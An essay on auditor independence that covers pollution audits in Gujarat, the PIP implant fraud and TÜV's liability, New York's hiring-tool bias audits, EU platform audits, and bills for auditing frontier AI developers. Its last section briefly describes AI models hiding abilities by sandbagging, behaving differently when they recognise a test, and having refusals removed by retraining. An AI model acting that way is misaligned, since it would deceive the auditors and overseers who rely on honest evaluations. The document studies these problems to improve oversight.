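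The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The threat to the worst polluters was real, since about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. If a regulator never acts on audits, better auditors might change the reports without reducing pollution.

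Under either set of rules, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Some were probably exempt or had closed, but others took the risk of not filing, and the study found signs that these included very dirty plants.

### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much assignment, central payment, higher fees or checking would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately.

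The evidence on the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at the reformed plants, but rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. Under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate when one of their readings had recently been checked, which suggests that the fear of being caught mattered.

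Duflo and her colleagues argue that higher pay, checks on auditors' work, random assignment and fixed prices depended on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can go on inventing figures. If checks are the only change, plants can still hire auditors known to be lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but prices are not fixed, an auditor can still underquote and skip the tests. The study did not test random assignment by itself, so I would not read it as proof that the measure would work if a legislature adopted nothing else.

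### Measurements and judgments

The checks worked because a pollution reading has a right answer, which a college could find by sampling the same outlet a few days later. Much of an auditor's work cannot be checked this way. Two honest accountants may disagree about how much of a doubtful loan a bank will recover, so a gap between their figures would not show that either was biased. Paying auditors to agree with a checker could also teach them to guess the checker's opinion. Assignment and central payment should suit such work better than accuracy pay, because they remove the reason to please the client even when nobody can measure the result.

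Duflo and colleagues are also cautious about other sectors, and suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business. They warn that the results might have faded after two years, for example if the colleges had begun to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

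The experimental support for having a third party assign auditors is therefore real but narrow. It is strongest for facts that someone else can cheaply measure again. The Project On Government Oversight had considered the idea for company accounts, and American legislators took it up for AI developers in 2026.

### Notified bodies and the hidden silicone

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, even under the new rules, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for that day. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) also had advance notice of audits, and used it to hide the unapproved silicone in its breast implants.

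European product law relies on notified bodies, mostly private certifiers that a member state approves and notifies to the European Commission. Under a 1993 directive, the maker of a high-risk medical device could have a notified body assess its quality system and the device's design. If the device passed, the maker could put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The maker chose the notified body and hired it under a private contract.

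The directive required notified bodies to be independent and to have enough scientific staff to assess the devices they certified. They could demand any information they could justify needing, and the maker had to allow all necessary inspections. But they only had to make "appropriate" periodic inspections. The directive provided that they "may" visit unannounced and test products, which left the decision to a certifier hired by the maker.

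PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, which approved its quality system in 1997. The approved design used a gel from the American supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and the company deleted the gel purchases from its computer records.

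PIP did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. Its purchases fell sharply from 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In 2004 PIP bought none of the gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the implants might rupture early and the substitute gel could cause inflammation.

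### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

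The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. However, they had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to decide whether its certificate could stand. The court disagreed with the German appeal court and said that the purpose of certification was to protect patients. But it left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation from a negligent certifier.

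The court accepted that notified bodies needed some discretion, given the strict rules on their independence and expertise. This reasoning treats an auditor's independence and expertise as a partial substitute for a defined scope. The PIP case shows the risk of doing so, because even excellent engineers at TÜV could have missed a gel they never tested.

The duty to be alert closely resembles the English suspicion rule of the 1890s and has the same weakness, because an auditor who examines little will rarely find a reason to examine more. The neglected check was also much like the comparison of cotton and yarn that the Kingston auditors had omitted.

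### Surprise visits become compulsory

The EU had already begun to change its approach. In 2013 the European Commission gave notified bodies guidance on unannounced audits, for which they had no established practice. The Medical Device Regulation of April 2017 then made such audits compulsory. It applied from 26 May 2021, and it settled several questions that the directive had left to the certifier:

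- The notified body must audit the maker at least once a year, and must make an unannounced visit at random at least once every five years. It must not show the maker its plan for these visits.
- During an unannounced visit it must test a sample of the devices or of what is on the production line.
- For the highest-risk devices, its regular surveillance must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought or produced match the quantities in the finished devices.
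- As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same maker for more than three years in a row.

The check on quantities might have been more effective against PIP than the surprise visits. PIP used the unapproved gel for about seven and a half years, so a surprise visit every five years would have fallen within that period, but possibly not until 2007. Comparing the quantities of gel and implants every year should have revealed a discrepancy by the end of 2004.

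The Regulation widened what notified bodies must examine but kept their main financial tie to manufacturers, who still choose and hire them. It did not adopt anything like Gujarat's assignment of auditors.

### TÜV's liability in the French courts

French courts took a long time to agree on whether TÜV was at fault. The commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

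In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a separate set of claims. It held in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that TÜV should have checked where PIP's raw materials came from, especially as breast implants were already under suspicion. It upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million in all. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 women whose documents did not show that they had received the certified model.

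The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV at fault in May, but only for part of the period. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stressed the many claims the court had dismissed. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the ruling contradicted both the EU court's judgment and a January decision by the Versailles appeal court.

TÜV had a reasonable argument that it did not have to read PIP's business records, since the EU court had said that certifiers had no general duty to do so. It also argued that comparing the gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made was complicated, because PIP bought many materials for many products and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV added that until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'.

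In May 2023 the Cour de cassation nevertheless upheld the finding of fault. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The German courts had worked from a different account, in which TÜV never inspected business records. The gel purchases missing from the purchasing records the auditors had seen were a sign of non-compliance and justified a surprise visit. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered. The complexity TÜV cited might excuse missing a small shortfall, but hardly a year without any purchases. The ruling is less useful against a certifier that never opens the purchasing records.

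The Cour de cassation also found fault with how both appeal courts had dated TÜV's liability. The court in Aix had counted from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the court in Paris from September 2006, although it had found that PIP's gel purchases were too low before then. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), on the Paris case, adds that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary played down the problems they found and grew steadily closer to PIP. Narrow scope was therefore probably not the only weakness in these audits.

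Liability to patients gives a certifier a reason to be strict regardless of who pays its fees. But that reason is weaker if the certifier has to pay compensation only many years later. According to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*, the court in Toulon made the first final awards in January 2026, nearly sixteen years after inspectors found the gel. The victims' lawyer said 371 women would receive between €6,000 and €47,000 each.

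## The first mandatory audits of algorithms: New York City and the European Union, 2021 to 2025

In late 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, the first law to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool in the city unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

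The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. It regulates the auditor in detail but leaves much of the standard vague, whereas New York's law prescribes an exact calculation but has few rules about the auditor.

### Who may audit a hiring tool

The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which took two drafts and two public hearings to settle them. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It disqualifies anyone who:

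- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company at any point during the audit.

The last item closely follows the test the SEC had reached by the 1960s. But both it and the employment bar apply only during the audit, so a vendor's employee who had never worked on the tool could quit on Friday and start auditing it on Monday. The rule does not limit how long an auditor can keep the same client or what else the auditor can sell to that client.

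It also has no competence test. "Capable" refers to impartial judgment, which a person can have without knowing any statistics. Algorithm auditors, like company auditors in 1844, had no established profession with examinations, so DCWP would have found a qualification hard to write, but it could still have required some relevant experience.

### The impact ratio

DCWP was much more exact about the minimum contents of an audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6.

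American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 needs justification. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, and the city's guidance confirms that it need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

A ratio of 0.6 cannot show why the tool chose women at a lower rate. The tool may have penalised them unfairly, or a smaller share of the women who applied may have had experience the job requires. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability.

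The ratio also does not reflect sample size. It is 0.6 whether the tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, or three of ten women and five of ten men. If a tool gives each of ten women and ten men the same 40% chance of selection, the numbers of women and men selected will still differ by two or more about half the time.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss large differences near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

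A worked example from DCWP, in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", shows how much one candidate's score can change another group's ratio. Two groups tie for the highest rate. One consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the group's rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and the ratio for the other group, 16 Hispanic men, would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own rate. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

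Small samples are a good reason to combine data, and DCWP lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it has contributed its own. Pooling can also hide a low ratio at one employer. Suppose the ratio of 0.6 comes from an employer with 100 applicants of each sex. Other employers using the same tool add 900 applicants of each sex, and the tool selects 45% of the added women and 45% of the added men. The pooled rates are 43.5% for women and 45.5% for men, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.96.

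Auditors could do more than the required calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of access and evidence in AI auditing, finds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also objected to the calculation itself. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list impact ratios, demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems they met when they built software for these audits. They work for an auditing company and would gain from more extensive audits, but the examples above suggest the criticism is fair.

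### How auditors interpreted their role

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. Some prepared companies for audits, while others carried out the audits, advised on fixing the problems found, or certified that an audit had followed proper procedure. Several did more than one. The interviewees based their claims to competence on backgrounds including social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, although the city did not require it.

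Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some thought they could advise a client and still be independent. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors of listed companies from selling them certain other services. One auditor said he had to work closely with clients on their record-keeping before he could do a good audit. An independent auditor can do little with useless data, but another firm could have helped the clients with their records.

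Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor. The final rule clearly forbids this because that department's staff work for the employer, so better drafting would hardly have helped without enforcement.

Access to data was a more serious gap, because the law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and has no obligation to cooperate. Auditors said that some vendors were reluctant to release data and that non-disclosure agreements blocked access to it. One said that the guidance on sampling was so thin that an auditor in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The rules prohibit auditors from inferring a candidate's race or sex, but some auditors inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans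 are.

These interviews cannot show how common such practices were. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had also commented on the city's draft rule, so they were not neutral about it. Still, auditors had little reason to invent stories that made their own industry look bad.

### Most employers published nothing

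In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices that job applicants were supposed to find. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Groves and colleagues searched less systematically and found 19 audits, five of them from vendors that the law did not require to be audited.

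Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, so the missing audits do not show that about 95% of them were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this problem. An employer with no audit on its website may use no tool, use one that falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law.

Employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools fall outside the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore does not need an audit, but would need one if it gave the score 51% of the weight. An applicant cannot see the weights and has no formal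 way to challenge the employer's decision.

Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test for this reason, while industry groups wanted to keep it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that lobbying by vendors and large employers had watered down the definition. Both sides' public comments fit that account but do not prove what persuaded the city.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer can see its results before deciding whether to publish them, and a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing could reach about $550,000 over a full year at the top rate, but an employer is unlikely to be fined if nobody checks whether it has published.

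### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

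DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP lacked technical expertise but seldom asked the city's technology office for help, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports.

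The Comptroller called these violations potential, and one company may account for several of them. The sample included only companies that had published something, so it does not show how many other companies should have published but did not. Still, the findings are decent evidence that DCWP was missing faults in documents it already had.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because most of the test complaints never reached it. It cited limited resources and agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the cases the Comptroller had identified.

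The agency has since gained staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, announced in September 2026 to help DCWP build cases. These specialists could check an auditor's calculations, but the rule still sets no standard of auditor competence for them to enforce.

### How much the auditor clause was to blame

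The auditor clause probably explains few of the missing audits. An employer that decides its tool is outside the law never hires an auditor, so rules on the auditor's independence and competence don't affect it. In the formula for audit quality, the chance that a problem is in scope is then zero. Because enforcement was weak, employers risked little by interpreting the law in their own favor or ignoring it.

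The clause does help explain the confusion among the auditors who were hired. It let them combine advice with auditing, and it gave employers no way to tell a qualified auditor from an unqualified one. It does not explain the vendors' control of the data, which was a failure of access, or the gaps in what the ratio measured, which came from the audit criteria. Stricter rules about auditors would have improved some of the published reports, but employers that published nothing could have continued to do so.

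### The European Union's rules for auditors

The Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company whose service has been designated cannot avoid an audit by deciding that the law does not apply to it.

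Article 37 of the Act sets the main conditions for these audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds procedures for choosing auditors, giving them access, selecting methods and writing reports. The contrast with New York is large:

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | No limit | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit |
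| Longest time as auditor | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
| Fees that depend on the result | No express ban | Banned |
| Competence | No test | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence |
| Access | No duty on the vendor | The platform must open all relevant data and premises and answer questions |
| Assurance level | Not stated | Reasonable |
| After a bad result | Publish it | Respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and justify any refusal |

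The limit on other services only bars an auditor from having advised a platform on the matters it now audits. The auditor can still sell the same company unrelated services or audit its accounts. Ernst & Young audited both Google and Meta in the first round under the Act, and it was already auditing their parent companies' accounts. The accounts audits have long brought the firm large fees, which it might not want to risk over a dispute about content moderation.

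The ten-year limit matches the basic limit for auditors of listed companies in the EU's 2014 reform. It will not force any platform to change auditors until the 2030s, so it can hardly have affected the first reports.

The ban on contingent fees means that an auditor cannot earn more for a favourable opinion, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

Requiring "proven expertise" is better than New York's approach of setting no competence requirement, although the Act does not specify a qualification or set up a register of approved auditors. The platform itself must check that its auditor meets the conditions before signing the contract, though the Commission can object later. The Act at least allows specialists who are not accountants to do the audits. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, examined Wikipedia, and the consultancy FTI examined X.

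The duty to give access is probably the most useful difference. It falls on the company that runs the algorithm and holds the data, whereas New York put the duty on the vendor's customer. It covers premises and oral questions as well as documents. The Act also forbids the platform to hamper or unduly influence the audit. The access duty helps a competent auditor more, because an auditor must still know what to ask for.

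The delegated regulation requires "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels in ordinary audit practice. EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, the EU's own summary of the audit rules, goes further and calls the audits a critical mechanism "to guarantee" that platforms manage systemic risks effectively. No audit can guarantee this, so the summary could widen the expectation gap among people who read it but not the regulation.

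### Strict auditor rules and vague criteria

The platforms began to publish their first audit reports in late 2024. For each obligation, an auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations where the Commission was already investigating the platform. Their caution is understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers often most wanted an independent opinion on those obligations.

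Some of the Act's obligations are easy to audit. A platform that removes a user's post must usually give the user a reason, so an auditor can sample removals and count the missing explanations. Other obligations are much harder to audit. The platform must assess "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's welfare, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, but the Act gives no figure for how effective those measures must be.

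Suppose a platform finds that teenagers see ten videos about extreme dieting in an average week, and changes its recommendations so that they see seven. One auditor might call the measure effective because exposure fell by 30%. Another might call it ineffective because seven is still too many, or because an inexpensive alternative would have cut the number to two. Both could be honest experts with full access to the data. If an auditor adopts the platform's own target of eight, the platform will in effect have chosen the standard for its own audit, and the auditor will reach a positive conclusion.

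New York's audits had nearly the opposite problem. Any two competent auditors with the same data should calculate the same impact ratio, but that ratio measures too little to establish whether a tool is fair. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who worked with Local Law 144, argues that mathematical tests of bias are not enough on their own and proposes fuller criteria. These would make the audits more informative but also more dependent on the auditor's judgment.

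Detailed rules about auditors are still useful when the criteria are vague. Independence may matter even more then, because nobody can check an auditor's generous reading of "effective" the way the colleges in Gujarat checked pollution readings. Banning auditors from advising the client or charging contingent fees slightly reduces the temptation to please the client, but auditors still hope to be reappointed.

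Strong access rights also help, because they let an auditor report that exposure fell from ten videos to seven even if the law does not specify how far it should fall. Readers can then apply their own standard. If the report contains only the word "positive", they have to trust both the auditor's judgment and a benchmark that the platform may have chosen.

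## Early proposals and bills for auditing advanced AI, 2022 to early 2026

New York's bias audits and the EU's platform audits examine products already in use. From 2022, researchers and legislators also tried to work out how to audit the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of the worst risks at these companies, such as the theft of a model, can arise before the public has used the model. By early 2026 there were several detailed proposals and bills, but no American state had required such an audit.

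### Why AI developers are hard to audit

An AI model may behave differently during a test, unlike cash, which stays the same when an auditor counts it. The model may hide an ability by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can also adjust a model to give good answers on tests they know about without fixing the underlying fault.

Even if a model does not deceive its auditors, random testing can miss rare dangerous answers. If one request in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, an auditor who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of seeing one. If the public sends ten million requests a day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers in that time.

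Secrecy also makes auditing difficult. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore have a good reason to restrict access to the weights, but they can also use this risk as an excuse to keep auditors out.

Few people have the skills to audit advanced AI, and many of those who do hold shares in the companies they would audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. It would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees of that company could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. These restrictions are looser than the SEC's rule for accountants, and the paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could become a front for a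 subcontractor who does all the work.

There are also no generally accepted audit criteria for these models, so an auditor may have to use the developer's own framework.

### Three things an audit could examine

An auditor could check whether an AI developer followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether the model is safe. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards on any model that scores above 60% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

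- **Compliance.** The auditor checks that the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and added the safeguards if the score was above 60%. This mostly takes records and interviews, and an accounting firm could do much of it.
- **Adequacy.** The auditor asks whether 60% is a sensible limit and whether the test measures anything useful to a real attacker. This takes expertise in biology as well as AI, and honest experts may disagree.
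- **Safety.** The auditor tests the model and tries to get past its safeguards. This takes access to the model and skill at attacking it.

A company can pass one of these audits and fail another. A model that scores 50% complies with the framework but may still be dangerous if the limit should have been 30%. A careless company could also break its own rules and release a harmless model. A statute that requires only "an audit" lets the company choose which kind, and a compliance audit is usually the cheapest and least embarrassing.

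### Who should pick the auditors

In 2022, Raji and colleagues made the main early case for regulating the auditors themselves. They proposed that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor, and cited the Gujarat experiment in support. They also proposed an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors, and a public registry containing at least a summary of every audit.

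They preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services and the evidence that it improves them is mixed. Studies of American accountants found that changing the licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. The evidence for training is better. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

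Raji and colleagues also found that every scheme they surveyed required accreditation if it let the auditee select and pay the auditor. New York's 2023 hiring rules, by contrast, let the auditee do both without requiring accreditation.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked whether governments should do the auditing themselves. They compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, and the information was sensitive or costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence under government oversight.

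On this basis they recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and run simpler tests. They estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the division makes audits better. Aviation, for example, might be safe for other reasons. Still, the recommendation is sensible for secret weights, because a government body does not depend on the developer for fees and may already have staff cleared to handle sensitive information. British and American government institutes tested some models, but only under voluntary agreements with the developers.

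### From queries to weights and internal documents

Researchers also tried to define what "access" to an AI model means. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished these kinds:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's requests | Standard tests and manual attempts to defeat safeguards |
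| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each answer | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | Stronger attacks, study of how the model works, and a search for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing faults to their source and checking the company's methods |

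If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a black-box auditor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. A white-box auditor can briefly retrain the model to stop refusing and then ask again. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, so the result affects how closely the company must guard them.

White-box access does not include the developer's documents, so an auditor with complete access to the weights still could not tell whether managers had ignored a warning from staff.

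*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum, which is compatible with the other paper's view that such access is not enough. But it also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This is too strong, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

Casper and colleagues suggested protecting the weights by letting auditors run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the model, or by having them work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. In principle, these methods would resolve much of the secrecy objection, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one such system only on small models that were not in commercial use. Google had already lobbied on the issue in 2021, telling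 EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. *SB 1047* (2024), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, describes the bill's audit requirement. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before using a model commercially or releasing it. The auditor would have needed accreditation from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

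Legislators removed the proposed division and the accreditation requirement from the bill in August, after the AI developer Anthropic and others had objected to the division. The final text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required a developer to "annually retain a third-party auditor" from January 2026. The auditor would write a report, but the developer no longer needed a certificate to release a model.

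The bill did not define a qualified or independent auditor. It required a state agency to issue binding rules on auditors' independence and effectiveness by January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, auditors only had to follow "best practices for auditors", though Casper and colleagues had found in January 2024 that there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits. By contrast, the bill itself barred members of the board that would approve the agency's rules from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

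The audit clauses also seem to have been drafted hastily. The bill required auditors to follow regulations issued under a subdivision that dealt with computing thresholds, but the audit rules were in the next one. A penalty clause apparently meant for auditors who lied cited a paragraph about the developer's duty to publish the report. A court might have corrected both mistakes, but an auditor accused of lying could have used the second as a defense.

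The scope was much better. Auditors had to assess compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, which covered all three objects of audit: whether the developer followed its safety protocol, whether the protocol was good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care, and whether the developer had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

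Auditors could see "unredacted materials" when necessary, a term that clearly covers documents but may not cover model weights or interviews with staff. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its approach was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a complaint about the whole bill rather than audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill before the committee added the certificate, so their opposition shows little about their views on auditors.

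### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured third-party evaluation and legal protection for the people who do it, but took no position on any particular bill.

The next bill, SB 53, mainly required developers to publish their safety protocols and the results of their risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) added a yearly third-party audit and presented it as implementing the academics' advice. The audit would start in 2030 to give the small AI audit industry time to grow.

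The audit proposed in SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047's, because the auditor would check only whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. SB 53 set no particular standards for these protocols, so a developer worried about a bad audit result could make its protocol less demanding, although it would have to publish and justify the change.

The long delay had some merit, because a law that requires more audits than competent people can perform will lead to bad ones. But people are unlikely to train as auditors if nobody has to hire them, and a fixed date would have given them a reason to start. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill in September 2025, and it is unclear why. The committee's analysis lists opponents of the bill, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but they too had taken their positions before the committee added the requirement.

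SB 53 as enacted requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

New York also dropped an audit requirement. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators there and in Illinois were considering bills with yearly third-party audits. The New York bill, the RAISE Act, at first required developers to retain a third party for an independent audit, much as SB 1047 did. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had no such requirement, and she and the legislature agreed to bring the Act closer to California's law. The reason for dropping the audit is again unclear. Illinois kept its audit requirement and enacted it in July 2026.

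### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the models, in addition to doing their own tests.

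To qualify, evaluators need substantial expertise in the risk concerned and experience testing models. They must also have adequate information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. Broadly, they count as independent if they do not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the code does not specify how large a fee would create dependence.

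This is a better definition than SB 1047 had, but a developer may do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through a full risk assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A developer that uses the second exception must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the lack of outside evaluation in its report to the EU's AI Office.

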